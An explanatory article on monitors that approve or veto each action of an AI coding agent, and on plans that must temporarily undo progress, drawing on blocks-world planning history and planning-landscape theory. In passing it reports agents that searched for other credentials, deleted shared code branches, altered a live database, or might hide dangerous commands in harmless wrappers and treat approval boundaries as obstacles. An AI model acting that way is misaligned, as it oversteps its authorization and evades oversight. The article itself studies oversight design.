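# Step-by-step approval and plans that must move backward to succeed

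## Approval monitors, progress judgments and plans that go backward

Step-by-step approval is a way of supervising an AI agent, a program that carries out a task by taking its own actions, such as editing files or running commands. A person or a second program approves or blocks each action before it runs. Some supervisors check whether the action is dangerous. Others judge whether it brings the task closer to completion, and that judgment can be wrong when the agent has to undo finished work to complete the task.

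### Replacing a library

Software maintenance offers an everyday example. A web application handles dates with a library, a package of code written by someone else. The library's maintainers have abandoned it, so a programmer tells a coding agent to move the application to a successor. Forty files call the old library. The application has 200 automated tests, each a small program that checks one piece of behavior, and all 200 pass. (The numbers are invented, but the situation is fairly common.) The successor installs under the same name, so the two libraries can't be installed together, and its functions take their inputs in a different order.

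The agent's first edit changes one line in the file that lists the application's required libraries. Sixty tests now fail because forty files still call the functions the old way. If no one intervened, the agent would repair those files one by one, and the number of passing tests would rise from 140 back to 200.

But suppose a monitor tries each proposed edit on a scratch copy of the project, counts the passing tests, and blocks any edit that lowers the count. It blocks the first edit. The agent can't start with any of the forty files either, because a file rewritten for the new library breaks and lowers the count while the old one is still in place. The project keeps its 200 passing tests but still depends on the abandoned library.

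A *state* is everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. Here, it consists of the contents of the files and the installed libraries, along with the test results that follow from them. An *action* takes the project from one state to another, and a *plan* is a sequence of actions meant to end in a state that satisfies the goal. The goal here is made up of two conditions, or *subgoals*. The new library must have replaced the old one, and all the tests must pass. The tests already pass at the start, but the agent has to let some fail temporarily to switch to the new library.

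A *progress measure* φ assigns each state a number for how close the task is to completion. An action that leads from state s to state s′ is a *backward step* when φ(s′) < φ(s). If φ counts passing tests, the first edit lowers it from 200 to 140, so the agent's plan is *non-monotone*, meaning that it reaches the goal but contains at least one backward step.

Whether an action counts as "backward" depends on the measure. If the monitor counted satisfied subgoals, the first edit would achieve one and undo the other, so the score would stay at 1, then reach 2 when the last test passed. The test count is a poor measure here because it starts at its maximum, so no edit could raise it above its starting value. But a programming team already has that number, which is a good part of why someone would use it.

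The verdict also depends on what counts as one action. If the agent had submitted all forty-one edits as a single patch, the count would never have dropped. Designers of real monitors define an action for reasons that have little to do with progress. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the automatic reviewer in the company's coding agent treats a chain of commands as one action. This rule is part of an effort to judge what a command really does, so that an agent cannot hide a dangerous operation inside a harmless-looking wrapper.

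A *step monitor* is a person or program that approves or blocks each action before it runs, and a *veto* is its decision to block an action. A *false veto* blocks an action that belonged to a safe plan that would have succeeded. This definition is narrower than the ones behind the error rates that developers usually publish. Anthropic counts any benign action that its reviewer blocks as a false positive, including a harmless edit in a plan that was going to fail anyway. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026), a paper on programs that check mathematical solutions, uses a closer term, "false rejection", for when the checker rejects a correct step in a solution that is correct throughout.

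In mathematics, anyone can show afterwards that a rejection was wrong, because the whole solution is written before the checker starts. A run-time veto stops the plan, so somebody has to run the agent again without the monitor to find out whether the plan would have succeeded. The monitor's judgment in the library case is still understandable, because an agent that had changed that line by accident would have produced the same sixty failures. At the first edit, the test count can't distinguish a blunder from the start of a sound plan.

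### Blocking or training, progress or harm

The test-counting monitor acts at run time, so it can block an edit before the agent makes it. The same judgment can instead serve as a reward in training. The agent then makes the edit, receives a low score, and over many such episodes becomes less likely to propose similar edits. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train agents partly on an *approval reward*, an overseer's judgment of how useful an action will prove. A mistaken veto at run time leaves a log entry, which a programmer can read and overrule. A mistaken penalty in training may leave an agent that no longer suggests replacing the library, and no blocked action would appear in the log.

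The other distinction is between judging whether an action advances the task and judging whether it is harmful or goes beyond what the user authorized. An action can pass either test and fail the other, so neither is just a stricter version of the other. Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. That is a resourceful next move if judged by progress, but the company's reviewer is meant to block it because nobody gave the agent permission to use credentials that may belong to another task.

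The library edit is the reverse case. It is a step backward by the test count, but it harms nobody and the programmer can undo it with a single command. Claude Code's auto mode, the setting in which Anthropic's reviewer operates, allows edits to files inside the project without review because version control (the system that stores earlier copies of the code) keeps them open to inspection. The command that downloads the new library would go to the reviewer. By default, the reviewer makes an exception for packages already on the project's list, though it is less clear how it would treat one that the agent had just added.

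OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that limits its access to files and the network. According to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the agent's reviewer, review begins only when Codex asks to exceed those limits. So neither product would veto the first edit for breaking tests. The test-counting monitor is a design that someone could easily build, but it is not typical of the reviewers most programmers now use.

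### Where step approval came from

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described the general form of this idea in 2014 and called it approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after thinking it over at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating, rather than pursuing a goal of its own. The scheme allows backward steps, because Christiano wanted the overseer to give higher ratings to actions with better expected consequences, and a well-justified retreat could therefore get the highest rating. But the agent is limited by what the overseer understands. An approval-directed chess player makes the moves its overseer thinks are good, so it does not play a brilliant sacrifice that the overseer cannot follow.

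*The spectrum* (2022), by the research organization Ought, makes a broader case for judging how a system works instead of the results it gets. It gives two reasons. For long tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, results arrive too late to learn from, whereas people can judge short pieces of work now. And a system trained on a measure of results may learn to earn high reward through behavior the designer did not want, which is called *reward hacking*. Ought says that getting the benefits of judging the work itself requires first breaking the long task into short ones that are "independently meaningful". The first edit in the library case does not meet this condition, because it makes sense only together with the forty repairs that follow it, and someone who sees it alone sees a broken application.

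Researchers first tried step judgments on written reasoning, mostly in mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used grade-school word problems to compare training on final answers with training on individual solution steps. They asked human annotators to find the first major mistake in each solution, meaning a step that stated something false or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Every step from that point on was labeled "incorrect", which would have included a later step that repaired the mistake.

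Changing the library would not count as a mistake under this definition, since nobody has to undo the change; the agent only has to get the tests passing again. So a monitor can judge single steps without penalizing every temporary loss, if its instructions are to check whether the goal is still reachable and whoever applies them can tell.

Uesato and colleagues used such labels to train what is now called a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution instead of only its result. In one of their training methods, the program drew 96 candidates for the next step and kept only the one with the highest score, which is close to vetoing the other 95. Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI applied the approach to harder problems and rewarded each correct step of the reasoning, as OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) describes.

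*Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) defines a step's score as the probability that the step contains no error, given the question and the steps up to and including that one, so later steps do not affect it. The score of the whole solution is the product of the step scores, so a single step rated at 0.1 limits the solution's score to 0.1 or less.

An action in the world often cannot be judged right or wrong on its own, as a line of algebra usually can. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), reviewing the move from mathematics to agents, notes that the correctness of an individual agent action is not clear-cut and that researchers have had to estimate it from eventual outcomes. Such a score is partly a judgment of progress, because it reflects whether the step leads to success as well as whether it is valid.

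According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the tool's default settings at first asked the user to approve every file write and command, so nobody could start a large task and walk away. Users grew tired of the prompts and clicked through them or switched them off. Anthropic and OpenAI both responded by having a model decide which actions to approve. OpenAI released its reviewer in April 2026, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that automatic review would be the standard setting for new sessions on most of the company's subscription plans from August 14 of that year.

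The argument for these reviewers is that they can stop a harmful action before it runs. Anthropic's internal log includes one incident in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code on a shared server, and another in which an agent tried to alter the structure of a live database. Giving the first agent a bad grade afterwards would not restore the branches. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, also argue for keeping the reviewer separate from the agent. The agent has been trained to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run.

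### When a good plan meets a veto

Short steps seem easier to check, at least for people. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024) reports a user study in which participants analyzed data with an AI assistant, one version of which worked a step at a time. Participants said they could concentrate on each small piece, which made them more confident in their checking. Four of them also complained that the system didn't show them the next step. For them this was an inconvenience, but a monitor judging the first library edit lacks the same information, and whether that edit was sensible depends on the next step.

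When does a step monitor that judges progress block an action from a safe plan that would have succeeded, and what is lost with each way of preventing this? Such a false veto can happen only if the agent's plan includes a backward step, meaning one that lowers the monitor's measure of progress, and the monitor's rule vetoes the step because of that drop even though later steps would have made up for it. The agent must then take a detour if it has another plan without a backward step, and it fails the task if every plan that reaches the goal includes one.

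What the agent may do after a veto therefore also matters. Codex returns the reviewer's reasons to the agent and, according to OpenAI, tells it not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround, but to find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. That instruction is sensible when the blocked action was dangerous. If the same instruction followed a veto from a monitor that judges progress, the agent in the library case could only stop and ask.

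The remedies all change what the monitor judges or how much of the plan it considers. With *lookahead*, the monitor judges an action by the states predicted several steps later, so its verdicts are only as good as the predictions. In *plan-level review*, the reviewer approves or rejects a whole proposed sequence of actions at once, so it sees the forty repairs along with the first edit. But whole plans are harder to judge than short steps, and the reviewer approves actions before anyone has seen how the earlier ones turned out. The monitor can also stop judging progress and look only for harm and for damage that nobody could repair. It would then allow the library edit, but it would also allow an agent to break sixty tests and never fix them.

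## Why some goals cannot be reached without undoing finished work

In the library case, no order of separate edits kept every test passing. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI in which a program works out a sequence of actions before anyone carries it out, have asked since the early 1970s whether a given task has such an order. They have mostly used toy blocks, because anyone can check a claim about three blocks by hand.

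*On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992) describes the usual rules. Each block sits either on the table or on one other block, and the table has room for all of them. A block is *clear* if nothing is on top of it, and the only action is to move one clear block to the table or onto another clear block.

### Two problems with the same goal

One example has three blocks, A, B and C, and a goal with two subgoals: A on B, and B on C. The finished tower has C at the bottom and A at the top.

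In the *Sussman anomaly*, C starts on top of A, and B stands alone on the table. Allen Brown proposed the problem, and Gerald Sussman, then a doctoral student at MIT, made it famous. In the other problem, which can be called the *rebuilding problem*, A starts on B, and B and C are on the table. Both problems take three moves to solve.

| | Sussman anomaly | Subgoals that hold | Rebuilding problem | Subgoals that hold |
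|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | C on A, B on the table | 0 | A on B, C on the table | 1 |
| Move 1 | C to the table | 0 | A to the table | 0 |
| Move 2 | B onto C | 1 | B onto C | 1 |
| Move 3 | A onto B | 2 | A onto B | 2 |

The best plan for the anomaly never goes backward, although its first move satisfies no new subgoal. Every plan for the rebuilding problem includes a backward step, because B starts on the table and has to end up on C, but it can't move with A on top of it. A must therefore come off while B is still on the table, which reduces the number of satisfied subgoals from 1 to 0.

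In both problems, the first move leaves all three blocks on the table, with the same two moves still to make. So a monitor that blocked every drop in the count would let the agent reach that state in one problem but not in the other, only because A started in a different place.

### Finishing one subgoal at a time

The anomaly became famous because early planners unnecessarily undid finished work when solving it. One was STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971. Tate, in *Interacting Goals and Their Use*, explains that STRIPS relied on what Sussman called a linear assumption, that the planner can finish one subgoal before starting the next.

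Suppose STRIPS works on the subgoal "A on B" first. It moves C to the table and A onto B. To achieve "B on C", it then has to take A off B, put B on C, and put A on B again. The plan has five moves instead of three, and the number of satisfied subgoals, counted from the starting state, is 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2.

After the second of those moves, A is on B, and B and C are on the table, which is the starting position of the rebuilding problem. STRIPS could have reached the goal without a backward step, but the move that achieved its first subgoal made one unavoidable. An agent under a monitor that counts subgoals could make the same mistake with the monitor's approval, then be vetoed when it tried to take A off B.

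Nau (1993), in *Enabling-Condition Interactions and Finding Good Plans*, gives another five-move plan, which starts by putting B on C while C is still on A and then has to take B off again. Nau remarks that the anomaly wouldn't matter to anyone who didn't care about plan quality, since the wasteful plans do reach the goal. That is true for an unsupervised agent, but a monitor that vetoes every backward step stops both five-move plans partway with false vetoes.

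STRIPS did not detect when it had undone a finished subgoal, but HACKER, the program in Sussman (1973), did. HACKER was a problem solver meant to improve with practice by building up a library of procedures. Its *protection* mechanism recorded the subgoals it had achieved and checked for any action that would undo one. HACKER changed its plan when it found such an action, called a "protection violation".

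According to Tate, HACKER first tries to solve the anomaly by putting A on B, as STRIPS does, but then has to clear B, which causes a protection violation. It reverses the order and puts B on C while C is still on A. It then can't reach A without taking the tower apart, which is another violation. After both orders fail, HACKER allows the violation and produces the same plan as STRIPS. If protection had been absolute, HACKER would have found no plan for a problem that can be solved in three moves with no backward step.

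If Tate's description is right, HACKER should do better on the rebuilding problem, even though that problem forces a backward step and the one it would fail on does not. If HACKER starts with the goal of A on B, it violates that protected goal when it takes A off to move B. It then reverses the order and starts with B on C. Because A on B is not yet protected, HACKER can lift A, put B on C and put A back.

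### Repairs that interleave the subgoals

HACKER fails on the Sussman anomaly because it reorders whole subgoals, while the solution has to split one of them. Getting A onto B takes two moves, clearing A and then moving it. B has to be put on C between those two moves.

Austin Tate's program INTERPLAN, written at the University of Edinburgh, used the violations to detect this. It failed in both orders, as HACKER did. After the second failure, it identified the condition whose achievement had caused the damage (A must be clear) and moved it to just before B on C. Tate calls this *promoting* the condition. INTERPLAN then cleared A, put B on C and put A on B. The whole run took about two seconds of computing time. Tate acknowledges that this repair can't solve the problem if two conditions can't hold together whichever is achieved first.

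Richard Waldinger's repair, from the same period, worked backward from the end of the plan. Hendler, Tate and Drummond (1990) list it under *goal regression* in *AI Planning*. Suppose the planner has a plan for A on B and must also achieve B on C. Adding the new action at the end would undo A on B, so the planner works out what must be true one action earlier for B on C to hold at the end. Moving A onto B doesn't disturb B on C, so the planner inserts the new action before that move.

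Later planners dropped the assumption that actions must have an order from the start. Earl Sacerdoti's NOAH left the actions of a plan unordered until there was a reason to order them. In the anomaly, the reasons come from the rule that a block must be clear to move. B must go onto C before A goes onto B, because A would cover B. C must come off A and go to the table before B goes onto C, because B would cover C. These two constraints give the three-move plan.

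These planners kept a narrower form of protection. *Evaluating the tradeoffs in partial-order planning algorithms* says that most practical planners of this type use some kind of goal protection, and compares three that guard against all, some or none of the threats to a subgoal. Such a planner typically protects a condition between the action that brings it about and the action that needs it. It doesn't need to protect a subgoal that happens to hold early if nothing in the plan relies on it yet.

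All of these repairs revise a plan before execution. INTERPLAN could move the clearing of A earlier in the plan and start again from the initial state. An agent that has already put B on C can only add to the actions it has taken, so it must take a backward step and remove B to make the same correction.

Sometimes going back is impossible. Tate (1975) gives swapping the values of two computer registers as a typical case of interacting goals. Copying the second value into the first register raises the count of achieved subgoals from 0 to 1, but it also erases the value that the second register was supposed to receive. If no copy exists elsewhere, the goal is now out of reach. Saving the first value in a spare register beforehand solves the problem but does not raise the count. A monitor that judged the first move by subgoals gained would therefore favor overwriting the first value before it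 was saved, which makes the swap impossible.

### Serializable subgoals

The computer scientist Richard Korf named the property that STRIPS and HACKER had relied on, and defined it in 1987. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) reports that he called a set of subgoals *serializable* if they have an ordering in which they can always be solved "without ever violating a previously solved subgoal in the order".

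The rebuilding problem counts as serializable because of the phrase "previously solved". Suppose the planner takes the subgoals in the order B on C, then A on B. A is already on B at the start, but that subgoal comes second in the order, so it doesn't count as previously solved when the planner lifts A off. The planner then puts B on C and A back on B without undoing anything it achieved in order. The subgoals are therefore serializable, even though every plan lowers the number of satisfied subgoals at some point. So serializability doesn't guarantee that an agent will get past a monitor that counts satisfied subgoals.

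A monitor could instead count subgoals in order, stopping at the first one that doesn't hold. The scores for the rebuilding problem would then be 0, 0, 1, 2, with no backward step, because A on B doesn't count until B is on C. But someone has to know the right order first. If the two subgoals were reversed, the monitor would score the starting position as 1 and object to lifting A.

The anomaly is harder to classify. The same order works if the planner takes C off A before it puts B on C, so the subgoals seem to be serializable by the 1987 wording. But Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, discusses HACKER's stacking problems as cases of non-serializable subgoals. The wording there is that "once a subgoal is satisfied, it need never be violated" to satisfy the rest. Putting B on C while C is still on A fails that test. The classification depends on whether the planner may choose how to achieve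 the first subgoal or must be able to continue however it achieved it. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* makes the general point that a planner needs the exact strategy for each subgoal as well as the order.

Anthony Barrett and Daniel Weld refined Korf's classes in 1994. Subgoals are *trivially serializable* if a planner can take them in any order without undoing anything, and *laboriously serializable* if some orders work but a good share fail. The class also depends on the planner. The teaching slide *Subgoal Interactions and Planner Selection* states the condition for two subgoals relative to a class of plans: every plan in the class for one subgoal must be extendable to a plan for both. In the anomaly, the one-move plan "B onto C" is a dead end for a planner that can only add actions at the end and must keep what it has achieved. A planner that can insert actions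 anywhere can put "C to the table" first and continue, so the anomaly is trivially serializable for it. An agent partway through a task is in the same position as the first planner.

*What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (2023) defines a stricter notion. Roughly, a list of conditions is *optimally serializable* from a given state if every shortest plan for the first few can be extended to a shortest plan for one more, with the earlier conditions kept in place. By this definition, a planner given the right order can solve the rebuilding problem greedily, even though it forces a backward step, but it cannot solve the anomaly that way. In the rebuilding problem, the shortest way to get B on C is to lift A and move B, and putting A back completes a shortest plan for the whole goal. In the anomaly, the shortest way to get B on C is to put it there at once, but C is still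 on A, so the rest of the goal cannot be reached without moving B again.

A good order exists fairly often, at least in the problems that researchers use for testing. Lipovetzky and Geffner, in *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, found that many benchmark problems are easy when the goal is a single condition, and that a simple blind search could both split a compound goal into a sequence and solve the parts. *On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings* (2011) describes a quick heuristic for ordering goals automatically that works in the blocks world, among other domains. But the anomaly can still cause problems for planners much more recent than HACKER. Lipovetzky describes a version with *n* blocks, all on the table except for the one that belongs at the bottom, which sits on the one that belongs at the top. This version could make FF, a leading planner of the early 2000s,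 fail altogether.

Progress can also be slow even when the subgoals are in the correct order. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a stack of disks must be moved from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The sensible order of subgoals is largest disk first. With *p* disks, the shortest solution takes 2^*p* − 1 moves, and the largest disk moves exactly in the middle. With ten disks, a count of subgoals completed in order therefore stays at 0 for 511 moves before it rises to 1. A monitor that only prohibited backward steps would allow this solution, but one that also required some gain within a few hundred moves would stop it.

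### Puzzles where the finished part has to come apart

Undoing finished work is harder to avoid in sliding-tile puzzles and Rubik's cube than with blocks. The Eight Puzzle is a three-by-three frame with eight numbered tiles and one empty square. In the version Korf uses, tiles 1, 2 and 3 belong in the top row and the empty square in the center.

Suppose that tiles 1 and 2 and the empty square are in place, and tile 3 is in the middle of the bottom row. Tile 3 belongs in the top right corner, which touches only two squares, and tile 2 occupies one of them. If tile 2 never moves, the tile now in the corner can leave only through the other square. The corner is then empty, but only the tile that just left can fill it. Tile 3 can never get in, so every solution has to move tile 2 out of its correct place.

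Korf lists a sequence of twelve moves that puts tiles 1, 2 and 3 and the empty square where they belong. The number of these four in place, at the start and after each move, is 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. At three points, none of the four is in place.

Korf calls such a sequence a *macro-operator*, or macro. A macro may undo subgoals the solver has already achieved, but by its end it has restored them and achieved one more. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson had already generalized finished STRIPS plans into reusable "macro actions" to save planning time, but Korf's purpose was to handle subgoals that don't serialize. His program keeps a table with one column for each subgoal. For each column in turn, it looks up the macro that fits the present position and applies it, without any search. A reviewer who approved each macro as one unit would see the number of achieved subgoals only at the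 ends of macros, where it never falls.

For the Eight Puzzle the table needs 35 macros. For the three-by-three-by-three Rubik's cube, which has about 4 × 10^19 positions, it needs 238, none longer than 14 twists. The program's solutions are longer than necessary. On the two-by-two-by-two cube they average 27 twists, while the average position is 8.76 twists from the solved state. *Complexity Results for Serial Decomposability* shows that it is also hard to test whether a problem has the structure Korf's method relies on. This test is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time.

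Korf also tested whether a progress measure could guide someone through the small cube. A computer calculated the distance to the solved state from each of the 3,674,160 positions. Korf then compared these distances with four plausible scores, such as the number of pieces in the right position and orientation, or the number of neighboring pairs that fit together. None of the scores had any positive correlation with being close to the goal. For almost every value of every score, the average distance was within 10 percent of the overall average. The one notable exception was that positions scored as nearly solved were farther from the solution than average.

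This is worse than in the block problems, where counting subgoals misjudges only one move. On the cube, the number of correct pieces is almost no guide to whether a position is nearly solved. A monitor that relied on this count would not work even if it allowed the count to drop for a few moves.

Korf points out in a technical aside that a shortest plan never goes backward if each subgoal is defined as "be one move closer to the solution than before". Such subgoals serialize perfectly, but checking whether a move satisfies one requires searching for the solution or storing a table of every position. Any task that has a solution also has some progress measure under which the best plan looks like steady progress, but computing that measure's values may be as hard as doing the task. This section therefore calls a backward step unavoidable when it is unavoidable under a measure that is practical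 to compute.

### Which interactions make block stacking hard

Gupta and Nau showed that planning, at least with blocks, is difficult for reasons other than the one illustrated by the Sussman anomaly, which had been a standard example for two decades.

Finding some plan is easy. Moving every block to the table and then building the towers from the bottom up moves no block more than twice. Finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large instance. A simple hill-climbing method, which improves the present state step by step without looking ahead, optimally solves all problems with what Gupta and Nau call *deleted-condition interactions*, unless they also contain what the two call a *deadlock*. In a deleted-condition interaction, achieving one condition destroys another that the plan still needs, as in the anomaly. Most researchers would have blamed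 these interactions for the difficulty of finding a shortest plan.

Their method treats a block as in place only if it and everything underneath it, down to the table, agree with the goal. If a clear block can go straight to its final place, the method moves it there. Otherwise, it takes a misplaced clear block that the goal doesn't put on top of anything and moves it to the table. On the anomaly, it moves C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B.

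In the rebuilding problem, A starts on B, as the goal requires. But B is on the table when it should be on C, so only C counts as in place. Lifting A therefore doesn't reduce the number of blocks in place. The comparison table covers this measure and the others, including one that Korf suggested for blocks, in which the planner adds "C on the table" to the list of subgoals.

| Progress measure | Sussman anomaly | Rebuilding problem |
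|---|---|---|
| Subgoals that hold | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 1, 2 |
| Subgoals that hold, with "C on the table" added | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 2, 3 |
| Subgoals that hold, counted in order from B on C | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 1, 2 |
| Blocks in place, with everything beneath them | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 2, 3 |

Korf's extra subgoal makes every move in the anomaly count as a gain, but the rebuilding problem still requires a backward step. Gupta and Nau's in-place measure never drops in either problem. They prove more generally that every solvable problem of this kind has a shortest plan that never moves a block already in place, so no backward step is necessary in the ordinary blocks world under their measure. The forced backward step in the rebuilding problem comes from counting A's position as progress when the block under it is in the wrong place.

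The remaining difficulty is choosing which moves to make that don't put a block in its final place. Suppose A is on C and B is on D, and the goal is to have A on D and B on C. This is a deadlock, because each block is in the other's way and one of them has to wait on the table. A single block can also be in its own way, as A is in the rebuilding problem, where it has to come off B and later return to it. Choosing which block to set aside is easy with one deadlock, but when many overlap, moving one block may free several others, and finding the smallest set of blocks to move aside makes the problem NP-hard.

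In an example from Gupta and Nau, the move that resolves the most deadlocks makes the plan longer. Moving block j to the table resolves three of the six deadlocks, while moving a, d or g resolves only two. But a, d and g must all go to the table eventually, and once they have, moving j would resolve nothing. Any plan that moves j to the table takes at least 16 moves, and the best plan takes 15. A bad choice does little harm here, because the hill-climbing method never needs more than twice the shortest number of moves, even if it breaks every deadlock at random, so an agent that only has to finish could accept the extra moves.

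### Goal protection as an early progress veto

HACKER's protection and the test-counting monitor in the library case follow much the same rule: flag any action that undoes something already achieved. Protection failed on the anomaly because it required every subgoal that currently held to keep holding, even if the way it had been achieved blocked the remaining subgoals. The 200 passing tests are in a similar position to block A, because they pass with the old library, which has to be removed.

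Gupta and Nau's way of counting works quite well here too. If the monitor counted only tests that pass with the new library installed, the count would start at 0, rise to 140 with the first edit and reach 200 at the end. The edit that seemed to lose sixty tests would be the largest single gain in the plan. But this count requires someone to know before the work starts what the finished project will depend on. A blocks-world goal specifies this or lets a planner work it out. An instruction to replace a library also specifies it, but an instruction to make a slow program faster, or to find out why a server keeps crashing, does not.

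Unlike a simple monitor, HACKER also allowed the action after two violations, and the result was a longer plan that worked. A monitor that vetoes every backward step would leave an agent in the anomaly stuck after one greedy move, with its first subgoal achieved and no permitted way to reach the second.

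## How a progress score turns a temporary loss into a veto

A step monitor that judges progress needs a measure, which gives each state a score, and a rule for how far the score may fall. The simplest rule contains one number. The monitor approves an action that leads from state s to state s′ if

φ(s′) ≥ φ(s) − d

and vetoes it otherwise. Here φ is the progress measure and d, the *tolerance*, is the largest loss the monitor accepts in a single step.

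In the rebuilding problem, where block A has to come off B and go back on later, the number of satisfied subgoals runs 1, 0, 1, 2. With d = 0, the monitor vetoes the first move because 0 is less than 1, and the agent never makes the other two. With d = 1, the monitor approves all three. A designer can therefore avoid the false veto by changing the measure or loosening the rule.

### A measure under which good plans never go backward

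A state's *goal distance* is the number of actions in a shortest plan from that state to the goal. If the monitor uses the negative of this distance as φ, every step of every shortest plan is an advance, including the move that lifts A. Korf made the same point about subgoals that each bring the solution one move closer.

Such a monitor would never trap an agent either, because as long as the goal is reachable, at least one action reduces the distance to it, and the monitor approves that action. It would still veto steps in inefficient plans. The five-move plan that STRIPS finds for the Sussman anomaly has goal distances of 3, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, so the monitor would veto the second move, which puts A on B too early. This is a false veto under the definition, since the plan would have succeeded, but it only keeps the agent from taking a detour.

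But as with Korf's subgoals, computing the distance is about as hard as finding a shortest plan. A monitor that had this measure could do the agent's planning itself.

### Estimating distance by ignoring what actions undo

Practical planners estimate the distance to the goal. In the usual planning languages, each action lists the facts it makes true and has a *delete list* of facts it makes false. Moving A from B to the table makes "A is on the table" true and "A is on B" false. Around 2000, the fastest planners began to estimate goal distance by ignoring all delete lists, so that once a fact is true, it stays true in the estimate.

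Hoffmann (2011), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, analyzed an idealized version of this estimate, h⁺, which is the number of actions in a shortest plan for the simplified task. h⁺ never exceeds the true distance to the goal, because a real plan also works when nothing gets undone. The table compares h⁺ with the true distance and the number of missing subgoals, at the start and after each move. Lower is better in all three rows, so a backward step appears as an increase.

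| Estimate of what remains | Rebuilding problem | Sussman anomaly, best plan | Sussman anomaly, STRIPS's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| True goal distance | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 3, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| h⁺ | 2, 2, 1, 0 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 0 |
| Missing subgoals | 1, 2, 1, 0 | 2, 2, 1, 0 | 2, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0 |

The rebuilding plan moves backward only in the bottom row. At the start, h⁺ is 2 because the simplified planner has to lift A and move B, but never has to put A back. When the agent lifts A, it completes one of those moves but now has to put A back later, so h⁺ stays at 2. The mistake in STRIPS's plan increases the true distance to the goal, but h⁺ is too coarse to reflect the increase.

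Even h⁺ is NP-hard to compute, so FF, a planner from the early 2000s, quickly finds a plan for the simplified task that may not be the shortest.

### Valleys, benches and dead ends

Hoffmann treats such an estimate as a landscape in which a state's height is its h⁺ value, the goal lies at zero, and progress runs downhill. A *plateau* is a set of states of equal height among which the agent can move back and forth. An *exit* is a state at that height from which one action leads lower. A plateau is a *bench* if the agent can reach an exit without changing height and not every state on the plateau is an exit. It is a *local minimum*, or valley, if every route to a lower state first goes uphill. The *exit distance* is the number of actions on the shortest route to an exit, even if that route goes uphill.

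With d = 0 and φ = −h⁺, the monitor allows only steps that lower h⁺ or leave it unchanged. On a bench, the agent can move around until it finds a step that lowers h⁺. It can't leave a local minimum, because every route out includes a step that raises h⁺, which the monitor vetoes. So a zero-tolerance monitor can trap an agent only if the measure has local minima. A stricter monitor that required a gain in φ at every step would also stop the agent on benches.

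Hoffmann analyzed 30 standard test domains, including all those from the first four international planning competitions, and proved properties of their landscapes under h⁺.

| Landscape under h⁺ | Domains | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No local minima | 13 | parcel delivery by truck and plane, Towers of Hanoi, changing tires, blocks without a robot arm |
| Local minima, but a fixed bound on exit distance | 4 | air travel with refueling (at most 2), satellite imaging (at most 4), machine scheduling (at most 5) |
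| Local minima with no bound on exit distance | 7 | blocks with a robot arm, trucks that need drivers, oil pipelines |
| Dead ends that h⁺ fails to register | 6 | Freecell, airport traffic, delivery with limited fuel |

Only one of the 30, a simple task of visiting places that are all directly connected, has neither valleys nor benches. It is therefore the only one where a monitor could require a gain at every step. In the Towers of Hanoi, h⁺ equals the number of disks not yet in their final place. The puzzle has no valleys, but its benches grow exponentially with the number of disks.

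Hoffmann's main argument for the absence of valleys considers an action that begins a shortest real plan and also appears in some shortest plan for the simplified task. Once the agent takes this action, h⁺ falls by one if nothing later needs what the action destroyed, because the rest of the simplified plan is enough. If something later does need it, and the action has an inverse that restores it, then replacing the action with its inverse gives a simplified plan of the same length, so h⁺ doesn't rise.

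A truck that has to swap two parcels between two towns shows both cases. It loads the first parcel, drives over, unloads, loads the second, drives back and unloads. The values of h⁺ are 5, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. h⁺ stays at 4 on the outward drive because the truck will have to return, and it falls by 1 with each of the other five actions.

The argument fails when the simplified task allows a shortcut that is impossible in the real one. In one of Hoffmann's examples, a robot arm is holding block C, and block B sits on block A. The arm has to put B on the table and C on B. In the simplified task, it can stack C on B and then pull B out from under C, because B still counts as uncovered. That takes three actions, so h⁺ is 3. In the real task, the arm first has to put C down on the table, which raises h⁺ to 4.

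A zero-tolerance monitor would veto that move. The arm's only other option is to stack C on B, which keeps h⁺ at 3, and its only possible action after that is to pick C up again. The agent could repeat those two actions indefinitely, and the monitor would approve each one.

The blocks world has no local minima without the arm, when a single action moves a block from one place to another, even though the towers are the same. Hoffmann is cautious about generalizing from this contrast, partly because plans without an arm are also half as long. But the contrast is a warning to monitor designers that splitting one action into two can create a local minimum, much as submitting the library edits separately creates a drop in passing tests.

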